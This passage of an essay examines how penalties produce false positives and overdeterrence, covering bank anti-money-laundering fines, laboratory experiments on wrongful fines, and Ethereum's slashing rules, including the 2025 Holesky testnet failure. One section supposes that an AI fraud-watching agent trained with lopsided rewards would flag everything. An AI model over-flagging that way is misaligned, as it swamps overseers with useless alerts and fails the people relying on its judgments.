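- With a fine below 1,125, the bank saves money by not checking at all.
- With a fine between 1,125 and 9,250, it checks every transaction and reports the flagged ones.
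- With a fine above 9,250, the expected fine on an unflagged transaction exceeds the 10 it costs to file a report, so the bank reports everything.

In the top range, only 10% of reports are correct, the same as in a random sample. Prosecutions fall back to their level with no fine, and society is worse off than with no fine because the banks still pay for the checks and paperwork.

Becker's argument for very large fines fails here because the bank is an informant rather than the offender. A larger fine also cannot make up for the bank's uncertainty about which customers are criminals.

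Takáts concludes that fines on banks should fall as the harm from laundering rises. When laundering becomes more harmful, investigators should search harder, which makes a missed report riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same. If they uncover 8% of unreported laundering instead of 4%, the top range begins at 4,625, so a fine of 5,000 that used to produce useful reports would now produce useless ones. Takáts also concludes that the larger fines of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, may have been a mistake.

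Takáts's other main remedy is a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 10 would double the cost of a report and raise the start of the top range from 9,250 to 18,500. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, because the fee only needs to make needless reports expensive.

#### What happened to the reports

US data from the years before 2006 fit the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN, the US agency that collects the reports, imposed fines of $0.1 million for reporting failures in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of money laundered hardly changed. FinCEN complained of "defensive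 filing" by institutions that reported transactions whether or not they looked suspicious.

These are national trends with no comparison group, so other explanations are possible. Prosecutors may have had different priorities after 2001. The figures also count only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so they would miss a report that helped convict a drug trafficker of a more serious crime. Better software could also have increased the number of reports by making them cheaper to file. That would still be crying wolf in Takáts's model, but the fines would not be the only cause.

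Italian data allow a better test. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This contradicts the idea that pressure on banks always degrades their reports, but it is consistent with Takáts's model, in which a moderate penalty improves reporting and only an excessive one spoils it. The pressure on the Italian banks may not have been excessive. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) nevertheless call excessive reporting a crucial shortcoming that any system against money laundering has to address.

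The benefit of enforcement is also uncertain. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026) describes the economist Alessandro Peri's work on how rules in one part of the world can push laundering into other places and forms. If laundering moves in this way, a fall in laundering in the country that imposes the fines overstates the harm the fines prevent.

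#### When banks drop customers

A bank can also avoid fines by refusing to serve whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms or charities that work in war zones. Bankers and regulators call this de-risking. It is a clearer case of overdeterrence than excessive reporting, because most of these customers have done nothing wrong and may have nowhere else to go. Takáts's model cannot represent de-risking, because its bank handles a single transaction and earns nothing from it.

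Fines are only one possible reason for closing an account. Suppose a money-transfer firm brings a bank 300 a year in fees, costs 250 to monitor, and adds 100 to the bank's expected fines. The bank loses 50 a year and closes the account, which it would have kept without the fines. A firm that brings in only 200 would lose its account even if the fines were zero, because its fees would not cover the cost of monitoring.

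It is hard to tell whether banks close accounts because they fear fines or because monitoring makes the customers unprofitable, since banks monitor customers partly to avoid fines. Counting closed accounts does not separate the two causes. A change in fines that left the monitoring rules alone would be better evidence, as would a comparison of equally risky customers who bring in different amounts. If banks drop small customers and keep large ones with the same risk, low profit is probably the deciding factor. If they also drop risky customers who more than cover the cost of monitoring, fear of penalties is the more likely cause. Lower fines would not save every account, because most of the cost would remain if the regulator kept the monitoring rules.

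### Wrongful fines in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which penalties were wrongful. Rizzolli and Stanca avoided this problem with a theft game played by 192 students in Milan. Each student had some money and could steal €10 from another participant. A thief was supposed to pay a €10 fine, but the experimenters built in errors and told the students how likely those errors were.

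In a first study with 48 students, 29% stole when the system made no errors. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief was fined but honest students also had a 50% chance of being fined, 86.5% stole. The increases were large partly because the fine was no larger than the amount stolen, so any error made theft profitable. Under the economic model's formula, the fine needed to be €20 to offset errors of that size. Error rates of 50% are also far higher than would normally be acceptable in a working penalty system.

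In the second study, 144 students each made a single decision under one of four conditions. Where the table gives two amounts, each was equally likely.

| Error | Starting money | Honest student ends with | Thief ends with | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape the fine | €10 | €10 | €20 or €10 | 75.0% |
| Half of honest students pay it | €10 | €10 or €0 | €10 | 91.7% |
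| Half of thieves escape the fine | €0 | €0 | €10 or €0 | 94.4% |
| Half of honest students pay it | €20 | €20 or €10 | €20 | 77.8% |

In the first two rows, punishing the innocent appears to weaken deterrence more than missing the guilty does, although theft gains the student €5 on average in both. The last two rows show the opposite. The difference comes from the amounts of money at stake for the student. In the second and third rows, theft improves the odds of ending with €10 instead of nothing, and over 90% stole. In the first and fourth, it improves the odds of ending with €20 instead of €10, and about three-quarters stole. Ordinary risk aversion explains this, because €10 is worth more to someone who would otherwise have nothing. Rizzolli and Stanca found no sign of a further aversion to unjust punishment.

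Later experiments disagree about whether the two errors do equal damage. In *Judicial error and cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2016), an authority that sometimes made mistakes punished people who failed to contribute to a group project. Both kinds of error reduced cooperation by the same amount. *Hard labor in the lab* (Rizzolli and Tremewan, 2018) cites another experiment, on employers and workers, in which wrongful punishment again did more damage. It also notes that wrongful punishment did less harm in the 2016 study when the participants had voted on which error to risk. The vote may have made the errors seem more legitimate, or people who minded them less may have voted for them.

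Rizzolli and Tremewan's own results fit the standard theory poorly. Their participants earned €5 for the tedious job of centring 96 sliders on a screen and stated what they would pay to avoid doing it again. They could then steal from someone else. Anyone the system judged guilty either repeated the job or paid a fine of the amount they had stated. Some participants faced a lenient procedure and others a severe one, which convicted more of the guilty but also more of the innocent.

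Combining the severe procedure with forced work reduced the number of thieves the most. Under the standard theory, the fine and the forced work should have deterred theft equally. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that forced work and a severe procedure both express stronger disapproval of theft. But every penalty led those who still stole to take more. The total amount stolen therefore differed little between the groups, and counting only the thieves would have overstated the benefit of the harshest system.

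### What carries over to AI agents

The operators of AI agents can respond to penalties much as doctors and banks do. The crying-wolf problem should carry over most directly, because it depends more on lopsided penalties than on human psychology. A company that uses an agent to watch for fraud, and is penalised for every missed case but not for false alarms, has the same reason as Takáts's bank to flag everything. A training reward with the same imbalance could produce the same behaviour in a model, even if the model has no fear of penalties.

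The laboratory results are harder to apply to AI agents. The students cared about a wrongful fine because they had little money in the game and disliked losing it. A language model has no wealth, and a large company may barely notice a small fine, so neither has the same reason to be risk averse. A small operator with most of its funds in a deposit is more like the students. The students also could not leave the game, so the experiments test whether wrongful penalties make misconduct more attractive, but not whether those penalties drive honest participants away, which may be the larger danger for a marketplace of agents.

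Human judges also soften the effect of mistakes, which automatic penalties do not. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that US defendants who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants, even though innocent defendants are less likely to accept a plea bargain or express remorse, both of which normally shorten a sentence. The exonerated defendants' sentences were heavier when the evidence against them had looked stronger. Sarel's explanation is that judges who have doubts convict but reduce the punishment. Ottone, Ponzano and colleagues (2022), in *Miscarriage of Justice in Judges' Mind*, found similar leniency among laboratory participants acting as judges, who were also willing to pay for more evidence.

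Most people seem to share this concern for the innocent. In *Errors in the Pursuit of Justice*, Hudja and colleagues (2025) gave students and members of the public a fixed number of points to spend on reducing wrongful convictions or wrongful acquittals. Most prioritized reducing wrongful convictions without any legal instruction to, though some prioritized wrongful acquittals or sought a balance.

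Such leniency could keep honest operators in business. In the earlier example, an honest operator with a 2% chance of being wrongly penalized quit once the penalty passed 500. If a judge halved the penalty in doubtful cases, and all the wrongly penalized cases looked doubtful, the operator could stay until the full penalty reached 1,000.

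## Ethereum's slashing penalty: whom it hits and why it was cut in 2025

Ethereum slashes validators that contradict themselves. For each 12-second slot, the network picks a validator to propose a block, and every validator votes on the state of the record once per 6.4-minute epoch. *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's Eth2 Book, lists the offences: proposing two different blocks for the same slot, and casting two conflicting votes. Votes conflict if they differ but cover the same epoch, or if one covers a stretch of the record that encloses the stretch covered by the other.

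The ban on conflicting votes keeps the record permanent. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. Two incompatible versions of the record can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake vote for both, and slashing makes that attack extremely expensive. Anyone can check the evidence of an offence, which is a pair of signed messages.

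### How the penalty adds up

The network first deducts a fine from the validator's balance. The Pectra upgrade, which Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* dates to 7 May 2025, cut this fine from 1/32 of the balance to 1/4096. A standard validator stakes 32 ETH (ether, the network's currency), so its fine fell from 1 ETH to about 0.0078 ETH.

About 18 days later comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how much other stake the network slashed at around the same time:

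correlation penalty = 3 · *EB* · *SB* / *TB*

- *EB* is the validator's effective balance, the part of its stake that counts towards its votes.
- *SB* is the combined effective balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after.
- *TB* is the combined effective balance of all active validators.

The penalty reaches its maximum, *EB*, when *SB* is a third of *TB*, the share an attacker would need to make two versions of the record final.

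The network also charges the slashed validator as though it were offline, ignoring its votes, until it can withdraw its stake. Under Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification, that takes at least 8,192 epochs, or about 36 days, and longer if many validators are queuing to leave. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) puts this charge at 0.068 ETH for a standard validator, or about 0.0019 ETH a day, based on the 24 million ETH staked in August 2023. The daily charge is inversely proportional to the square root of total stake. With the 43.8 million ETH that *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports for the end of September 2026, it comes to about 0.0014 ETH a day, or 0.050 ETH over 36 days.

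For a validator slashed alone in 2023, the correlation formula gave 3 × 32 × 32 / 24,000,000, or about 0.0001 ETH. The software rounded this down to zero, so the validator lost about 1.07 ETH in total. If the network had slashed a tenth of all stake at once, the formula would have given 3 × 32 × 0.1, or 9.6 ETH, which the software would have rounded down to 9. The 2025 upgrade also removed this rounding to whole ETH.

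| Stake slashed at about the same time | Loss per 32 ETH validator, August 2023 | Loss per 32 ETH validator, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 1.07 ETH | 0.058 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 1.07 ETH | 1.02 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 10.1 ETH | 9.7 ETH |
| One third of all stake | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

The upgrade cut the penalty for an isolated slashing by a factor of about 18 and hardly changed the penalty for a mass attack. Under the old rounding, the correlation penalty stayed at zero until the network had slashed 250,000 ETH, or more than 7,800 standard validators, within the 36-day window. According to Eth2 Book, slashing never reached that level, so no validator paid a correlation penalty under the old rules.

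### Who gets slashed

In June 2026, Rated's *Slashings*, a public tracker, listed 573 slashed validators in 151 events. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken ran 108 of the validators, the financial company Bitcoin Suisse 99, and the staking provider Ankr 50, which together make up 45% of the total.

Slashing mainly hits the largest and smallest operators. Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243 slashings, and solo stakers, who run their own validators rather than paying a company to do it, account for 227. All the operators in between account for only 103. A large operator's mistake can affect dozens of validators at once. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that Bitcoin Suisse lost almost $200,000 in November 2023, when the network slashed nearly 100 of its validators. Under the current rules, the initial fines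 for 99 standard validators would total less than 1 ETH.

Conflicting votes are much more common than conflicting blocks. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) counted 248 slashings between the launch of Ethereum's staking system in December 2020 and May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for blocks. The network imposed 81% of the penalties within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence. *Playing it Safe*, by the staking company P2P.org, attributes 90% of slashings to double votes, 10% to double blocks, and none to votes that enclose one another.

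Almost all of these offences appear to have been accidents. Eth2 Book reports that every slashing but one seems to have happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two machines. A validator signs its messages with a secret code called a key, so two machines with the same key can sign contradictory messages even when both work properly. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks from specialist builders to validators. Rated does not record causes, so its data cannot confirm that the 150 events on its list other than the relay attack were all mistakes.

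Nearly every slashing on Ethereum has therefore been a false positive. The risk to an honest operator is still low, because slashings are very few compared with the number of validators.

### The Ankr incident

The network slashed 39 of Ankr's validators on 10 September 2025. They ran on SSV, a system that divides each validator's key among several operators so that the validator can keep working if one of them fails. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces the slashing to a mistake during maintenance, when Ankr ran a second copy of the validators outside SSV and the two copies cast different votes for the same epoch. SSV has safeguards against double signing, but they cannot control a copy of the keys used outside the system.

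SSV's monitoring detected the slashings at 13:17 UTC. SSV contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr had shut down the affected operators by 13:45, but the network had already imposed the initial fines. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), a notice from a community of stakers, also blamed operator error rather than a software fault. Some reports give a total of 40 slashed validators because the network had slashed another one about an hour and a half earlier. Cryptonewz (2025) links the earlier slashing to a move from another provider, Allnodes, two months before, and to a suspected second set-up with the same keys.

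News reports differed on how much the validators lost. Unlock BC (2025) reported that each of the 39 validators lost 0.3 ETH. CryptoSlate gave the same figure for one validator and estimated that the group would have lost more than $52,000 if the others had lost as much. Cryptonewz reported that the 0.3 ETH loss was that of a single validator with a stake of 2,020 ETH.

The reported fine of 0.3 ETH each is far too high for standard validators. The fine is 1/4096 of a validator's balance, so 0.3 ETH would require a stake of about 1,230 ETH, and a stake of 2,020 ETH would bring a fine of 0.49 ETH. If the 39 validators each had the standard 32 ETH, each fine was 0.0078 ETH and the total was 0.30 ETH, so the reported figure was probably the group's total. Missed-duty and correlation penalties over the next 36 days would have brought the loss to about 0.06 ETH per validator, or 2.4 ETH altogether,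 which was roughly $10,000 at the exchange rate implied by CryptoSlate's figures. Under the old rules, the same mistake would have cost about 42 ETH.

### Is a backup machine worth the risk?

Operators duplicate keys because a backup machine reduces downtime. If a validator's machine stops responding, the operator can leave the validator offline until the machine is repaired, or start a backup with the same keys. But the first machine may still be running, having lost only its connection to the operator. In that case both machines will sign, and the network will slash the validator.

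Staying offline is the better choice if

*q* × loss from slashing > cost of the downtime,

where *q* is the probability that starting the backup leads to double signing. In 2023, a day offline cost about 0.0019 ETH in penalties and the initial fine was 1 ETH. For a one-day outage, an operator comparing only those two amounts should have stayed offline if *q* was above 0.19%, or roughly 1 in 500. The fine was equal to almost a year and a half of downtime penalties.

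A slashed validator loses 0.058 ETH in total, made up of the initial fine of 0.0078 ETH and about 0.050 ETH in missed-duty penalties. With daily downtime penalties at 0.0014 ETH, the same comparison gives a threshold of 2.4%. Counting only the initial fine would give 18%, which is misleading because the fine is now the smaller part of the loss.

A validator also earns nothing while it is offline or slashed, and an operator who wants to rejoin after a slashing has to wait in a queue. Grandjean and colleagues put the reward for a successful vote at about 0.00001 ETH in 2023, or 0.0023 ETH a day, and the wait at more than 26 days. In the third quarter of 2026, stakers earned 2.63% a year, also about 0.0023 ETH a day on 32 ETH, and the wait was about 40 days.

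| Losses included in the comparison | Threshold for *q*, 2023 | Threshold for *q*, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime penalties and initial fine | 0.19% | 18% |
| The same, plus missed-duty penalties after slashing | 0.17% | 2.4% |
| The same, plus lost rewards and the wait to rejoin | 0.34% | 1.6% |

Ethereum cut the initial slashing penalty by a factor of 128 in 2025, but the risk an operator should accept rose only about fivefold when all losses are included. Most of the remaining deterrent comes from being excluded from validating for a month or more.

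These thresholds are for one-day outages and are lower for shorter ones. For a one-hour outage, counting only penalties, the threshold is now about 0.1%, up from 0.007% in 2023. It is therefore usually worth taking an extra hour to make sure that the first machine is off.

A large operator has even less reason to take the risk. If one mistake duplicated the keys to 1% of all stake, each affected validator would now lose 1.02 ETH, mostly through the correlation penalty. The threshold for a one-day outage is then about 0.13%, slightly lower than the 0.17% before the upgrade.

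The calculation changes if the network stops finalizing blocks. After four epochs without finality, Ethereum starts an "inactivity leak", which takes more from offline validators the longer they stay offline. By mike and barnabé's figures, a leak of 1,024 epochs, or about four and a half days, costs an offline 32 ETH validator 1 ETH. Slashed validators count as offline, so they pay this too. Under the 2023 rules, an operator would therefore have lost about 1 ETH by staying offline for the whole leak and about 2.1 ETH if slashed at the start, so running a backup was worthwhile unless the risk of double signing was close to 50%. Under today's rules, that threshold would be about 95%.

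Ethereum's slashing penalty discourages backups partly by design. Eth2 Book notes that the designers introduced the penalty for double blocks specifically to stop stakers from running a main and a backup machine at the same time. The loss of reliability has been small in normal conditions. Grandjean and colleagues found that an average of 99.46% of votes succeeded each day. Operators who want more protection can use a system such as SSV, which provides redundancy without a second copy of the whole key.

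### Why Ethereum cut the fine

The 2025 cut was part of EIP-7251, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal to let operators merge validators. Until then, a validator's effective balance could not exceed 32 ETH, so a company with a large stake had to run thousands of validators, each sending its own votes. In the opening post of the proposal's discussion thread, michaelneuder (2023) counted more than 830,000 validators and argued that the redundant ones put a needless load on the network. The proposal raised the limit to 2,048 ETH, so 64 standard validators could merge into one.

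Under the old rules, a merged validator of that size would have faced an initial fine of 64 ETH. An operator whose 64 separate validators all double-signed would have paid the same amount. But operators sometimes notice a mistake before it affects every validator. If the operator shut everything down after ten slashings, the ten validators would have lost about 11 ETH in all, whereas a single merged validator would have lost about 68 ETH through its first conflicting vote. Merging would have increased the loss by about 58 ETH, compared with about 3.4 ETH under the current rules.

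While defending high penalties for serious attacks, mike and barnabé wrote that "we also don't want to deter socially beneficial participation", and gave merging validators as their example. To avoid deterring it, they suggested a flat initial fine of 1 ETH, or one that rose more slowly than the balance. Under one formula for the slower-rising fine, a validator with 2,048 ETH would have paid 9.5 ETH instead of 64. They also proposed squaring the ratio in the correlation penalty, to make it 9 · *EB* · *SB*² / *TB*². If the network slashed a tenth of all stake, a standard validator would have lost 2.9 ETH rather than 9.6, but it would still have lost its whole balance if the network slashed a third.

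Ethereum adopted neither formula. It kept the initial fine proportional to the validator's balance but cut it to 1/4096 of that balance, so the largest possible validator pays 0.5 ETH. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, the reward for reporting an offence is also 1/4096 of the offender's balance, so the fine is just large enough to cover it. The cut reversed years of increases. Ethereum launched with low penalties while operators were learning to run the system, and the fine then rose from 0.25 ETH to 0.5 ETH and later to 1 ETH.

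The initial fine was originally meant to make it costly for validators to get themselves slashed on purpose. Eth2 Book doubts that they would gain anything by doing so and argues for abolishing the fine, which it says has only punished small stakers for faulty set-ups. It calls this "unduly harsh".

#### Lido's objections

Lido, which pools deposits from the public and distributes them among professional operators, was the largest potential user of merged validators, but it was not persuaded at first. *EIP-7251*, a study Aleksandr_V posted on Lido's research forum, estimated that merging would add between 9 and 196 ETH to Lido's yearly rewards for every 10 million ETH staked, which is almost nothing. Merging into a few large validators would significantly raise the expected loss from slashing. If an operator still had more than about 100 validators after merging, the expected loss would hardly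 change, but the actual loss would vary more from one incident to another. The study found no clear reason to support the change immediately.

Iashin, a researcher at P2P.org, similarly found in *Max Effective Balance Increase Slashing Risks in Pectra* that the lower fine would greatly reduce the total penalty, but that merging was still riskier for small groups of validators. The difference in risk nearly disappears for groups with more than about 65,000 ETH on a shared set-up. The extra risk therefore falls mainly on smaller operators, who are also the least able to spread their stake over many validators.

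Other obstacles had nothing to do with penalties. Some operators would have to run more machines to avoid having too much stake depend on any one of them. In the EIP-7251 thread, a Lido contributor explained that Lido's accounting assumed 32 ETH per validator and would take many months to rebuild and test, and that centralised companies could move faster. Another participant complained that the official text said only that the designers "could modify the slashing penalties", so readers had to search the code to find the new fine.

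#### How many operators merged

Merging began slowly and then spread. EconoTimes, citing the investment company Bitwise, reports that by the end of September 2026 merging had cut the number of validators from nearly 1.1 million to about 881,000, while the total stake rose to a record. Lido (2026) reports that validators of the new type held 32% of all stake in July 2026. Lido then began to convert more than 265,000 of its own validators, and expected the share to reach 52% and the total number of validators to fall to about 628,000. Little of that reduction had appeared by September, because converted stake had to wait about 40 days in the queue to rejoin.

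It is hard to say how much the lower fine contributed, because the upgrade that cut it also made merging possible, so operators never had the chance to merge under the old penalty. The fine also seems not to have been the only thing holding Lido back. The Block's *Lido begins consolidating $16 billion worth of staked ETH* (2026) reports that Lido expected to lose about 738.5 ETH in rewards while it moved more than 8 million ETH. On the forum study's most favourable estimate, the extra rewards would take nearly five years to make up for that loss. Lido said it went ahead to reduce the load on the network and to follow Ethereum's development plans.

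Lido also introduced its own penalty. Its professional operators must now post ETH as a bond, which Lido can seize to cover losses from slashing and other failures. Lido previously relied on their reputations and expected them to compensate depositors voluntarily. An operator may therefore have more of its own money at risk than before, even though Ethereum's fine is now much smaller.

### Penalties for going offline together

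Outside an inactivity leak, a validator that misses a vote pays the same penalty whether it fails alone or along with thousands of others. A 2024 proposal, *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, would increase the penalty when many validators fail in the same slot. The software would multiply the usual penalty by the number of missed votes in the slot divided by the average for the previous 32 slots, with the multiplier capped at four.

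The proposal rests on data about which validators fail together. Among validators that had been online in the previous epoch, pairs with the same operator missed a vote together 14.9 million times, compared with 8.4 million for randomly chosen pairs of similarly reliable validators. For longer outages, the difference was much smaller, 6.5 million compared with 6.0 million. The proposal aimed to reduce the advantage of large operators, but it hardly did so in the first test. Small operators paid about 1.4 times as much per validator as large ones under the existing rules, and nearly the same multiple under the proposed ones.

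Critics in the discussion feared that the penalty would hurt the people it was meant to help. A fault in widely used software affects solo stakers and companies alike, but a company can have staff on call at all hours to fix it. Validators in Latin America and Africa regularly miss votes because of slow connections, and the software might treat a regional problem as a correlated failure. Some operators there might then move their machines to Europe or North America, making the network less geographically diverse.

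The idea became EIP-7716, which Ethereum has not adopted. The first version was far too weak because its baseline adjusted to a large outage within about two minutes, after which the penalty returned to normal. A revision drafted in 2026 would charge a standard validator about $130 for a 24-hour outage that affected 10% of all stake, compared with about $6 for an isolated failure of the same length. It would also produce a new kind of false positive, since the software cannot distinguish failures with a common cause from unrelated ones. A validator that was offline for six hours while 40% of the stake was down would pay about $110, even if its own fault was unrelated to the others.

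### Did slashing discourage honest operators?

The most direct evidence that the penalty did not deter too many legitimate validators is that people kept joining. The number of active validators rose from about 572,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1.1 million before validator mergers reduced it. The initial fine was 1 ETH for almost all of that time. By November 2026, stakers had locked up 36.3% of all ether, according to EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026).

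Slashing is also too rare to have much effect on average profits. Rated puts the total amount slashed at 0.009% of all rewards validators have earned. In the year to June 2026, the network slashed 92 validators out of roughly a million. Even if each had lost its entire 32 ETH, the average cost would have been about 0.003 ETH per validator, compared with yearly rewards of about 0.84 ETH. A risk-neutral operator would have no reason to leave unless its costs consumed nearly all of those rewards.

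Neither figure rules out harm to a particular group. A solo staker with most of their savings in one validator may be much more averse to risk than a company that runs thousands. If fear of slashing led solo stakers like this to deposit their ether with a large provider instead, total stake would stay the same but the network would become more centralised. Convenience and large providers' better rewards would have the same effect, so a decline in solo staking alone would not show that slashing caused it.

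The 2025 cut offers a rough test of whether the large fine had made operators more careful. Rated's figures imply that the network slashed 50 validators in the year to June 2025, nearly all of it under the old fine, and 92 in the following year. Without the 39 Ankr validators, the second figure would be 53. Slashings of solo stakers fell from 36 to 26. Operators do not seem to have become widely less careful, which suggests that the extra 0.99 ETH in the old fine did little to prevent mistakes. But the numbers are small, operators were merging validators at the same time, and leaving out Ankr would be wrong if the lower fine had made Ankr less careful.

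The economic model also supports the smaller fine. Large fines make sense when most offenders escape, but on Ethereum the evidence is public and the network usually acts on it within minutes. The fine should then be close to the harm, and a single double vote does almost no harm. Offences involving a large amount of stake are the dangerous ones, and the correlation penalty rises with that amount.

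It is much harder to judge how well slashing deters attacks. An attacker who made two conflicting versions of the record final would lose at least a third of all stake, or about 14.6 million ETH, worth some $30 billion at November 2026 prices. That could explain why nobody has done it. Few people may also have had both the means and a reason to try, and past slashings do not show which explanation is right. The 2025 cut does not help settle the question, because it left the penalty for mass attacks almost unchanged. The one known attacker went ahead despite the fine, which for a lone validator was small enough that a modest profit could outweigh it.

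A contributor to the discussion of *EIP-8363*, a 2026 proposal about issuing new ether, argues that the stake at risk is now so large that any successful attack would have to be indirect, for example through stolen keys or government coercion. Slashing would then take money from the keys' owners rather than the attacker. It might make owners guard their keys better, but it would do little to deter the attacker.

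The record also comes mostly from periods when the network was working normally. In an emergency, many honest operators can risk being slashed at once, as they did when one of Ethereum's test networks failed in 2025.

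## The Holesky failure: slashing rules that delayed a repair

Holesky was a test network where developers and staking companies tried out changes before Ethereum's main network adopted them. Its tokens had no value. *Consensus-layer Call 152* (2025), a summary of a developers' meeting, reports that it had about 1.8 million validators. In February 2025 most of them voted for an invalid version of the network's record. Developers corrected the faulty programs in less than three hours, but the network took two weeks to recover, partly because Ethereum's slashing rules penalise validators that switch from one version of the record to another.

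### A wrong address

An Ethereum validator depends on two programs, one that checks transactions and one that follows the chain and casts the validator's votes. New validators join by sending their stake to a deposit contract, which has a different address on each network. Beiko and Havel (2025) explain in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* that three of the five main transaction-checking programs (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) had the wrong contract address for Holesky.

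The mistake began to matter at 21:55 UTC on 24 February, when Holesky adopted Pectra, the same upgrade that cut the slashing fine. Soon afterwards, a validator proposed a block that processed a deposit incorrectly. Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted the block, while Erigon and Reth rejected it. The chain split in two, and most validators followed the invalid side.

ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that by 22:44, 65% of the stake was voting for the invalid chain, just short of the two-thirds needed to make it permanent. ChainSafe develops Lodestar, one of the vote-casting programs, and ran validators with about 6% of Holesky's stake. It shut them down at 23:24 to stop the invalid chain from becoming permanent. The team behind Lighthouse, a rival program, had already shut down its own validators. The log in Prysm's *Testnet postmortems* puts the release of corrected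 software at 00:24. But three days after the split, only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025).

### Why validators could not simply switch

Ethereum makes its record permanent in two steps, described formally in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024). The first block of each 6.4-minute epoch is a checkpoint. A validator's vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to the current one, the target. If validators with more than two-thirds of the stake cast the same vote, the target becomes "justified" and can serve as the source for later votes. When the next epoch's checkpoint is also justified, the earlier one becomes final, along with everything before it.

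A checkpoint on Holesky's invalid chain was justified, with votes from 71% of the stake, but not finalized. Justification was enough to trap the validators that kept voting for that chain. Suppose chain A is invalid, chain B is valid, and they split after checkpoint 10, which is justified on both.

- In epoch 11, a validator on chain A votes from 10 to 11. Most others do the same, so A's checkpoint 11 becomes justified.
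- In epoch 12, the validator votes from 11 to 12 on chain A.
- In epoch 13, the operator discovers the mistake and wants to vote on chain B. Nothing on B has become justified since checkpoint 10, so the vote has to run from 10 to 13.

The vote from 10 to 13 encloses the earlier vote from 11 to 12, which is a slashable offence. Waiting does not help, because a vote from 10 to 50 would enclose it too. The validator can vote safely on chain B only after B has a newer justified checkpoint to start from, and B cannot get one without votes from two-thirds of the stake, most of which is in the same position. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, calls this the "trapping property". A validator that stopped after its first vote on chain A could still vote safely on chain B, since votes from 10 to 11 and from 10 to 13 have the same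 source and neither encloses the other.

Operators rarely have to check any of this because their software records every vote it signs and will not sign a conflicting one. This slashing protection normally prevents expensive accidents, but on Holesky it blocked the votes that the valid chain needed. It did not stop trapped validators from proposing blocks on that chain. By 27 February, the valid chain was producing 44% of its expected blocks with only about a tenth of the stake supporting it.

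### Turning the protection off

The first instructions, in *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* from 26 February, advised operators to bring their validators back with slashing protection enabled. The notes pointed out that any validator still able to vote with it enabled had probably never voted for the invalid chain. Developers planned to slash the others later, in controlled batches.

The next day, a Prysm developer known as Potuz proposed a faster approach in which all operators would switch off slashing protection and vote for the valid chain together. The network can slash a validator only after a block includes the evidence, so the valid chain might become final before the penalties removed too many voters. Potuz wanted at least 75% of operators on corrected software first, and still expected the attempt to fail. A failed attempt would at least speed up the removal of the trapped validators.

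Galaxy reports that other developers on the call had doubts. Saulius Grigaitis, who works on another voting program, thought the plan needed "too much coordination" because each program had its own procedure for disabling the protection. Jim McDonald warned that removing the trapped validators would take at least three weeks even after finality returned. A developer called Radek asked why they were practising a rescue that could never happen on the main network, where stakers would not agree to have most of the stake slashed.

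At 16:09 UTC on 27 February, EthStaker told operators in capital letters not to remove slashing protection. The developers went ahead with the coordinated vote at about 15:00 the next day, and at 17:29 EthStaker told operators to remove the protection. The vote got only 53% of the stake onto the valid chain. The Lodestar team reported in *Client testing call #27, March 3rd, 2025* (2025) that participation appeared to fall below 10% that night as machines crashed. The team also argued against slashing more validators yet, because the network might stop producing blocks.

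By 6 March, developers expected to wait until 28 March for finality, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Consensus Call #152 Writeup* (2025). Finality returned on 10 March at 19:21 UTC, after operators gradually moved enough validators to the valid chain.

Weak enforcement of the slashing rules helped the repair, and Prysm's report lists it under "Where we got lucky". Prysm counts about 56,000 slashed validators, roughly 3% of the total and fewer than the rules required. The programs that search for conflicting votes could not keep up, so many validators that should have been slashed kept voting for the valid chain and helped make it final.

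The slashing rules caused only part of the two-week delay. Even with slashing protection off, participation stalled at 53%, and reaching two-thirds took ten more days. By then the main obstacle was probably that many machines could not follow the valid chain or stay running. Slashing protection most clearly delayed the repair before 28 February, but many machines were already having trouble then, so some of those days would have been lost anyway.

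### The penalty for being absent

The loss of finality also set off the inactivity leak. Each validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 for every epoch it misses and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it votes correctly. In Pavloff and colleagues' account, the loss in each epoch is

score × stake / 2²⁶

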